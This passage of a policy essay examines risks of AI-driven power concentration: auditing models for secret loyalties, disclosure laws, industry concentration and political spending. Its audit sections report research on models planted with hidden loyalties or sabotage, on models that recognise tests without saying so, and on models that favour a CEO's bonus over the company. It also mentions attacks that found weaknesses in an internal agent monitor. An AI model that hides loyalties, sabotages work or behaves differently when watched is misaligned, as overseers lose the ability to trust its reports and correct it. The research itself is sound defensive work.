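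One commenter replied that publicity would not give the public a say, because whoever chooses the AI's goals holds the power. The commenter added that if the developers revealed what they had, the president would probably take control of it. This is a good objection to relying on publicity alone. Kokotajlo accepts that the same small group would still make the decisions, but thinks more people would join the argument beforehand and a takeover would be less likely.

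### Why information comes before other safeguards

Every other check on a developer needs information to work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee internal AI systems, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it. Outsiders can learn about a product on sale from customers' complaints, journalists' stories and researchers' tests, but they have none of these sources for a system that only the company uses. Other dangerous industries deal with this by giving officials early access to information. US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit their plans for a trial before they begin it.

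People who disagree about the danger can still support gathering evidence about it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested in 2024, notes that experts disagree about how likely severe harms are. It recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information that others can check. Its main measures are whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation, public disclosure and a system for reporting harm after a model's release.

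Outside scrutiny can also improve a company's own safeguards. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. David Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anyone inside the company who wanted to use those agents without supervision could have exploited such weaknesses.

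### How auditors look for a hidden loyalty

Disclosure by a company helps little if its model has a purpose that the company does not know about or will not admit. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei argued that researchers therefore need something like an MRI scan for AI, which would reveal a model's tendency to deceive or seek power before anyone relied on it. He wrote that testing behaviour alone is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists, because the answers may be informative but nobody should depend on them. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, and has since come to want more than transparency.

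Auditors' access can determine what an audit of this kind finds. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) explains that auditors can search training data for suspicious material and trace where it came from, test the model's behaviour if they can send it prompts, and use interpretability if they can see its internal values. In a 2025 experiment, four teams looked for an objective that other researchers had planted in a model. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which had only the access an ordinary customer gets, did not.

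Behavioural tests put the model in situations where a hidden loyalty should affect what it does. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends listing the people and organisations that might have had the motive and means to plant one, then comparing how the model treats each of them with how it treats similar people and organisations. For example, auditors could give a model the same invented evidence of fraud 100 times about a president and 100 times about each of several other politicians. If the model recommended investigating each of the others 90 times but the president only 40 times, it might be loyal to the president. It might instead be cautious about accusing any head of government, so the auditors would repeat the test with foreign leaders.

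*Loyalty Capture* (2026) used a controlled comparison of this kind on eight frontier models. Over 5,757 trials, the models advised a fictional company on investments that cost money now and paid off later. They could see that the chief executive, their supervisor, would get a bonus if the company reached a profit target. The researchers varied whether the company was on course to reach it. The models favoured the chief executive's bonus at the company's expense, and the control conditions ruled out the profit target itself as the explanation. Nobody had planted this loyalty, so a leader with an AI workforce might get some personal loyalty from it without asking.

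Auditors can also have a model write the user's side of a conversation or continue an ordinary document, since this may reveal information that the model withholds when answering as an assistant. Automated auditors, which are AI agents, can run thousands of these tests.

Models may behave well in a test because they recognise it as one. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an interpretability tool that can help detect this. One copy of a model turns the model's internal activity into a written explanation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the explanation alone. Training rewards explanations that allow an accurate reconstruction. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16 per cent of the time the explanations showed signs that it had recognised the test, although it never said so. Such signs appeared less than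 1 per cent of the time in real conversations.

An older tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's internal activity into "features" that correspond to concepts. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, which might contain a billion or more. To find a loyalty, auditors would look for signs that one person or organisation has special weight in the model's decisions. Those signs are hard to separate from ordinary knowledge, because any model trained on news will have many associations with a president.

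An audit rarely produces a confession, so auditors have to decide what counts as a finding. Researchers running an experiment know the answer and can mark the auditors' guesses, but in a real audit, a convincing finding needs behaviour that the auditors can reproduce and, ideally, support from a different method. For instance, explanations from Anthropic's new tool sometimes include made-up details, so the company's researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them independently.

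### What the audit experiments found

Auditors do well when a model makes little effort to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave an auditor at Anthropic five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. The auditor had access to about 2,100 test transcripts from an automated agent and classified all five models correctly within two hours, putting the probability of sabotage above 97 per cent for each of the three saboteurs. The agent's own summaries exposed only one of them. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two but lost it when combining thousands of transcripts.

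Human review is therefore still important, but it is slow. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) warned that people working without AI may not keep up as companies produce more models. Their automated auditor found seven of ten planted behaviours.

Models trained to keep a secret are harder to audit. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An automated auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per investigation, and the investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

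With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which used another AI model to generate varied prompts, raised this to 58 per cent. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was about 22 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points. Interpretability tools helped the auditor with the easiest models but slightly reduced its success on the harder ones, partly because it followed misleading clues.

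Newer interpretability tools have done better on some tasks. Anthropic's tool raised the success rate in finding one hidden motive from under 3 per cent to between 12 and 15 per cent, without access to the training data. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) compared models with a set of reference models and ranked their unusual features. In all six runs, the top-ranked features matched the planted objectives, one of which was to promote a fictional dessert brand. These objectives were small, artificial additions with obvious subject matter, so a political loyalty could be much harder to isolate.

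All these experiments used flaws that researchers had planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of tools for explaining models' behaviour, cautions that success with planted flaws may not carry over to flaws that arise naturally. This is less of a problem for secret loyalties, since somebody would have to plant those too, but a well-funded conspirator might plant them more skilfully than the researchers planted their flaws.

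According to Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, behavioural audits could probably catch a secret loyalty today, though this may change as models get better at keeping secrets. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, give reason for less confidence. Behavioural tests missed the loyalty they had planted when auditors didn't know whom it served, and usually missed it even when auditors did know. A check of the training data did find signs of it.

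Even unreliable audits could deter a conspirator who had to evade them repeatedly. Suppose each audit has a 22 per cent chance of finding a hidden loyalty, and the conspirator needs to plant it in five successive models. If the audits were independent, the chance of at least one discovery would be 1 − 0.78⁵, or about 71 per cent. The real chance would probably be lower, because a hiding method that gets past one audit may also get past the next. Auditors can make the audits more independent by changing their methods or bringing in a different team.

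Detecting a secret loyalty would also allow other safeguards to work. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* points out that public scrutiny and market pressure may be enough to deal with a loyalty that is publicly known. In July 2025, people found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes consulted Musk's stated views before answering politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and called it unintended. Whatever the cause, customers who knew about the behaviour could object or choose another model.

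### What the disclosure laws require

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose information. California's SB 53 applies mainly to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act sets duties for all providers of general-purpose models and stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies can sign a Code of Practice that explains how to comply. The table draws mostly on Kwon and Casper's comparison, which describes the rules as of January 2026.

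| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed September 2025 | Signed December 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models began August 2025 |
| Internal use | Quarterly risk summaries | Quarterly risk summaries | Applies to systems a company puts into service for its own use, except those solely for scientific research |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report throughout the model's life |
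| Whistleblowers | Protects some employees | No protection in the act | General EU whistleblower rules apply |

California's reporting duty was still in force in November 2026, when Goyal and colleagues described its narrow definition of a critical safety incident. New York's act also requires developers to register, so officials at least know which companies it covers. Neither law provides for independent verification of what companies report, and their summaries need not include the underlying test results.

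The rules on internal use matter most for concentration of power, because they cover models that the public cannot try. But a company could start using a new model internally just after one quarterly summary, almost three months before the next. In the EU, a company must provide a detailed report on a model when it places it on the market, but for a purely internal system the main document is a general safety framework.

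The EU Code comes closest to requiring developers to disclose whom a model obeys. Developers must describe how they use the model, including to build or oversee other models, and how the model should rank different kinds of instructions. This disclosure could expose an official policy of putting the chief executive above the law, but not a secret loyalty, which by definition differs from what the company discloses.

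Whistleblowers can fill some of these gaps, since an employee may have seen an instruction that the company left out of its report. SB 53 mainly protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that a model favoured the chief executive might not be protected. The company might not have to report the discovery either, since it could fall outside the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

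These gaps exist because lawmakers wrote the rules mainly to prevent accidents and catastrophic misuse. Charnock and colleagues do name concentration of power as a risk of internal deployment, and they propose disclosures that would provide more information about it. Developers would report roughly how many employees can use an internal model, how senior they are, which uses the company forbids, and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. If a company reported 400 users in January and four in April, a regulator would have reason to ask why.

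Publishing all of this could reveal business secrets. It could also speed up the race if rivals saw a company moving much more of its computing power to internal research. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the public a summary and sharing the sensitive details only with regulators or trusted third parties.

It matters who receives confidential reports. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, points out that the federal bodies able to evaluate frontier models belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to check models for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but no incentive to check for loyalty to the executive branch itself. State and foreign laws help here, though their drafters may not have had this in mind, because under them reports go to bodies that a US president doesn't control. SB 53's summaries go to a Californian agency, and the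 EU's model reports go to the European Commission.

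## Does the AI industry tend towards one dominant developer?

OpenAI dominated the AI industry in 2023 but lost that position within about a year. When Korinek and Vipra circulated the first draft of their paper that September, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model and OpenAI had most of the market. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three 17 months after its founding.

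The leaders had also drawn close together. Korinek and Vipra compared them using ratings from LMSYS, a system in which people judge two models' answers to the same request. The ratings work as they do in chess:

chance that model A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is A's lead in rating points. OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points, so it would win about 55 per cent of the time. Few customers would pay much extra for that.

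This history is evidence against the idea that an early lead lasts, but it is weaker evidence about the future because a newcomer today would need far more computing power than xAI needed in 2024.

### Concentration at each layer

Akimitsu calculated the HHI for the main layers of the industry as of July 2026. The last column of the table shows how many equal-sized firms would produce each score.

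| Layer | Largest suppliers | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | Top firm, 19% | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | Top three firms, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | Top three firms, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Top firm, 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |

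High-bandwidth memory is fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Packaging joins the two, and lithography machines print the circuits. Akimitsu gives no index for AI chips themselves, but one firm supplies about 86 per cent of them, so the index must be at least 86² = 7,396.

A monopoly in the chip supply chain does not by itself favour one AI developer. ASML and TSMC have no obvious reason to want a single customer, because it could bargain harder than several could. Their market power helps the largest developers mainly when chips are scarce, because suppliers then serve the buyers who committed money years in advance.

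An upstream monopoly can more easily hurt all of a country's developers at once. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, and banned exports of it to the United States in 2024. A steep price rise would barely matter, because gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost, but a manufacturer that lost its supply altogether could not make the chip.

The model layer is more concentrated by country than by developer. Akimitsu counted the frontier models each developer released in 2025 and got a concentration index of only about 490. Grouping models by country gives an index of about 5,539 for 2026, up from 2,977 in 2023, because American and Chinese developers now make nearly all of them. The 2026 figure covers only 23 models released by July.

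### What the usage figure leaves out

The low score for model usage is based on data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many companies. People who sign up for such a service want to be able to switch, so its data probably make the market look more competitive than it is. The data also exclude use of the ChatGPT app. Chinese open-weight models handled about 66 per cent of OpenRouter's activity in July 2026. Akimitsu acknowledges that the figures are a snapshot of one platform.

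An index based on revenue would probably be much higher. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, relays Financial Times figures that put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion in July and OpenAI's at just over $40 billion in August. If T is the revenue of all developers in billions of dollars, these two firms alone contribute:

10,000 × (65² + 40²) ÷ T²

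This falls to 1,800, the level above which US agencies call a market highly concentrated, only when T is about 180. For that, the other developers would all have to be small and together sell about $75 billion a year. Google is one of them, so a revenue index would very likely be above 1,800.

Even a high index would not prove that the industry is tipping, because the index measures shares at one moment and the leader can change. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI had a significant lead in users and revenue in late 2024. Less than two years later, Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI.

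Neither kind of index covers unreleased models, which is a serious gap for anyone worried about power. Suppose one developer has 40 per cent of the market and four others have 15 per cent each, which gives an HHI of 2,500. The leader then builds a much better model, keeps it for its own research and moves computing power away from its customers. Its share drops to 20 per cent, and each of the others rises to the same level. The index falls to 2,000, so the market looks more competitive just as the leader gains its largest advantage.

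### How far behind the followers are

Capability scores compare the developers more directly. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI and Anthropic both released models scoring above 155 on 5 February 2026. Google passed that level two weeks later and Meta on 8 April. The scores' uncertainty ranges are several points wide and overlap, so the true order could be different. The figures run only to May, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since.

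Release dates can also hide one company's lead over another. Two companies could release equally good models on the same day after one had kept its finished model to itself for three months and the other for nine, the two ends of Kokotajlo's guess. The second company would have built its model six months earlier.

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, so the four-month figure may understate the gap.

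The delay is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The best open-weight model on that measure in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months. Hacking could help someone seize power, so the gap in cyber capabilities matters more here than the gap in general scores.

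### Prices and customers

Anthropic's accounts contain some evidence of price competition. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third. Price reductions on new models and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million over the same period. Without them, revenue would have risen by about $6 billion instead of $5.4 billion, so roughly a tenth of the potential increase went to customers.

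Cheaper models also take business from the best ones. Willison cites data from Ramp, which issues payment cards to businesses. In July, the expensive Fable 5 accounted for 8 per cent of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic's models, and Opus 4.8 for 28 per cent. If a cheaper model is good enough for most customers, a developer with a slightly better one cannot take the whole market.

Open-weight models cost less, but often not by much. The investor Tunguz (2026) compared July prices for a typical mix of input and output. The median open-weight frontier model was about 15 per cent cheaper than GPT-5.2, and the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90 per cent cheaper. GPT-5.2 was seven months old by then, so the comparison doesn't show how much extra OpenAI could charge for its newest model.

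### Whether better methods or more computing power decide who leads

Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that methods have mattered a great deal to progress in AI. If progress came mainly from larger training runs, the richest developer would eventually win. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports how well the company's models predict text after pre-training. Three older models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same pre-training results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including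 some that set new records, and credited rapid algorithmic progress.

Anthropic's statement covers most but not all of its models. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread, noted that Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

Other developers' models fit Kaplan's point. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, about seven and a half times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-5. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored higher. Epoch AI labels both estimates speculative, but they would have to be very wrong for GPT-5 to have used more operations than Grok 4.

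Better methods help followers catch up. Epoch AI estimates that reaching a given capability takes about six times less training computing each year. If the leader uses g times as much computing as a follower, and the requirement falls by a factor of a each year, then the follower can match the leader's present model after:

years to catch up = ln(g) ÷ ln(a)

When a = 6, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power needs about 15 months to catch up. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) argues that the computing power needed to catch up has been falling by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. The same follower would need about ten months at the lower rate and less than seven at the higher one.

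Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, is evidence for the faster rates. It used about an eleventh of GPT-5's estimated training compute and came within 2 points of GPT-5's score less than six months later. With a = 6, closing an elevenfold gap would take about 16 months. Distillation could account for some of the extra speed, but followers would lose that help if the leaders stopped selling access to their best models.

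Algorithmic progress can favour leaders over followers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some methods work much better in large training runs. In his hypothetical example, a technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A developer that could afford only small runs would gain little by copying the technique.

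A developer may also keep its methods secret. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company believed it trained models more efficiently than its rivals and that disclosing its training figures would reduce its competitive edge, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He also expected progress to speed up as AI did more of the research, even if training runs grew little. A leading developer could then widen its lead without building noticeably larger data centres.

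### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents. The estimates cover research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
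| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

If these five were the whole market, the medians would give an HHI of about 2,219, close to the 2,000 of five equal firms. No firm was far ahead, and Google DeepMind may have had more than OpenAI. Anthropic has since been gaining on OpenAI. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. If both growth rates continued, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI within a year or two.

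Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and that about three-quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed itself. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little computing power and rent what they need.

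If one company could win by denying its rivals computing power, Google would be the best placed. So far, though, companies that own computing power have preferred to sell access to it. Google rents capacity to Anthropic, and SpaceX rents some of its own to both Anthropic and Google, although all three compete in AI. A company that expected to win the whole market soon would have less reason to rent capacity to its rivals.

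The supply of computing power could also become a tighter limit. Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI computing power goes to users other than the leading developers, so OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their computing power faster than total supply grows. Within a few years they may use too much of the total for this to continue. Each developer could then expand quickly only by outbidding the others or by paying for faster construction, which is already expensive. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI expects capital spending by the largest cloud companies to reach $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

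Anthropic has responded by reserving capacity far in advance. By November 2026 it had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. This is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The company can afford it only if sales keep growing fast, but growth slowed from about 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third.

Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It blamed the loss mainly on computing it had bought on short contracts, which costs significantly more than computing under its multi-year agreements. This price difference gives large developers an advantage beyond economies of scale in training, because a small company that cannot commit to spending billions of dollars over many years has to pay the higher price or go without.

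The figures therefore suggest that the industry will have fewer developers, though not clearly that it will have only one. Most of Anthropic's quarterly net loss of $23.3 billion was an accounting charge caused by the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares, so the loss is weak evidence that even a leader cannot survive. Anthropic had access to $146.6 billion, including an unused credit line. Investors who lend on that scale to two or three companies are unlikely to do so for ten. If demand fell short of their expectations, the large commitments could also cause one of the leaders to fail, which would concentrate the market further.

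### How automated research could change the contest

Computing power may become more decisive as AI takes over research, because someone has to test the ideas that AI systems produce. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Labour here includes work by people and by AI. If AI quadruples labour and computing for experiments stays the same, progress speeds up 2.1 times, or 4 times if computing also quadruples. Tadepalli applies this to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found faster progress at the company and attributed about 80 per cent of the increase to AI. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic would also have given its researchers more computing to keep up with the extra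 labour, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half.

The formula also roughly shows how much the differences in the table might matter. If each developer had equal research labour and spent the same fraction of its computing on research, OpenAI's software would have improved about 19 per cent faster than Anthropic's and 60 per cent faster than SpaceXAI's. Over a year, a 19 per cent advantage amounts to about two months of progress. A rival with slightly better researchers could make up that difference, but a 60 per cent advantage would be hard to make up year after year.

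These figures leave out the intelligence feedback loop, in which the leader's better internal model would also increase the labour term. It is hard to tell from published results whether this loop has begun. Radar Digital reports another METR estimate, that OpenAI's pre-training results have improved four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Capability scores did not show a matching speed-up, and researchers disagree about why.

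### Evidence that would settle the question

So far, the evidence fits competition among three to five developers better than a trend towards one. The leaders change places, their models have similar scores, and even companies with much less computing power are only months behind. Rising costs make it harder for a sixth or seventh developer to join them, but don't give any single company a clear advantage. The main reason to expect one dominant developer is still a forecast about automated research.

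Researchers can test the forecast by measuring the delay between the first and third developers reaching each capability level. At a score of 155 on Epoch AI's index, the delay was two weeks. Growth to several months at higher scores, while AI did more of the research, would be strong evidence of tipping. If the delay stayed at a few weeks through a year of much faster progress, the feedback loop would look weaker than its proponents expect.

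The difference in scores matters as well as the delay. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's models improved by about one point a month, so a developer two months behind was about two points behind. If automated research raised the pace to five points a month, a two-month delay would mean a 10-point difference, which is larger than the present gap between open-weight and closed models.

Both tests require the dates on which developers first had each capability internally, since release dates could hide the gap that matters most. They also require a measure of how much of the research AI is doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing the share of AI research that AI performs and how a company divides its computing power between uses, and gives figures for Anthropic. One company's figures can't show a gap between companies,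 so at least the three leading developers would have to measure the same things in the same way.

Outsiders could use prices to check whether a company is pulling ahead of its rivals, without needing developers' cooperation. Such a company could raise the price of its best model and keep its customers, or stop selling the model and still attract investment. Anthropic's discounts are a sign that it could not yet raise prices without losing customers. Withdrawing the model while still attracting investment would be more worrying, because investors would be funding a lead that customers could no longer see.

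## Can a lead in AI be turned into political power?

A developer far ahead of its rivals would still have to turn that lead into influence over the state. It could spend money on elections and lobbying, make the government depend on its models, or use the models to change what voters think. No company has such a lead yet, but events and experiments in 2026 give some idea of what each method can achieve without one.

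### Spending on the 2026 midterms

A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it does not coordinate with the candidates it supports. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in the 2026 congressional elections, according to White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026). Anthropic took in about that much revenue every ten hours in the third quarter, so the industry could afford to spend far more.

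Most of the money came from two networks that want different laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money was spent on elections.

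The two networks fought hardest over the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but Leading the Future did not gain an ally, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

The table also includes six other races from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). White and Stan give different totals for South Carolina.

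| Race | Spending by AI committees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York District 12, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Bores, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Alabama District 2 | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
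| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
| Colorado District 8 | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Ricketts won |

The money may have had an effect despite these losses. Democrats won control of Congress, as Chow reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026), so many of the Republicans might have lost by more without the money. AI was also unpopular, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The committees seem to have noticed, since Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The November results are therefore a poor test of what a determined campaign could do.

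Most of Leading the Future's spending in the general election went to safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* (White, 2026) explains this tactic using Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that was a model for the AI committees. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Its success rate was 91 per cent overall, but 56 per cent in the races where money could have changed the result. White thinks the donations to likely winners are meant to buy or reward loyalty. That loyalty may be worth more to a company than a few extra seats, since the winners will vote on AI laws.

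Political spending can also influence legislators by making them fear for their seats. Crypto committees spent $40 million on Ohio's 2024 Senate race, in which Sherrod Brown lost his seat, and one of them, Fairshake, publicly took credit. They spent $64 million to keep him from returning in 2026, but he won. Politicians now have less reason to fear crypto money, and AI donors have not yet had a victory like the one in 2024. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

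### The bill that Anthropic circulated

A company that lobbies on the wording of a law has to persuade far fewer people than one that tries to swing an election. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would not cover a president or chief executive who used an obedient model to gain power, unless they did so by one of those means.

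Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to go to federal court to block a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Independent evaluators would check developers' models, and the developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill then before Congress. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The court would have to consider how a ban might harm the developer and its users, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require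 it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could tighten the rules as AI improved. Hashim found the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on the risks of automated AI research.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the draft translated the company's published proposals and had been shared with a small number of congressional offices. The risk thresholds came from Californian law, and he agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them. He defended the role of the courts because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, but he accepted that the bar should not be so high that nobody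 ever uses it. He also promised to rewrite the section on state laws, whose wording he called "not precise enough".

Mowshowitz wants officials to be able to take a model down before arguing about it, because some mistakes with frontier AI would be irreversible. He also wants companies to be able to challenge the decision quickly in court. This would address much of Cimino's concern about abuse without making the government wait for a judge in an emergency.

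The episode shows both the reach of lobbying and a limit on it. Few citizens could privately give the right legislators a complete draft law. But Anthropic promised changes within days of the leak, and the draft remained a proposal. Hashim read the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself after a capricious executive branch had targeted it, and the company did have recent reasons to want protection.

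### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

A supplier gains power over a government that cannot do without its product. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, tested how much such power an AI developer has.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its account of how the dispute began from a later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

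On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. Allowing up to 180 days suggests that Claude was useful enough to be hard to replace at once. President Trump also banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

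Anthropic sued. Hegseth had used two laws, so two courts heard the case, and they disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation along with the wider bans. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that she found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". But her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains that a customer may reject a supplier's terms, but a government may not use its other powers to punish the supplier for refusing to change them.

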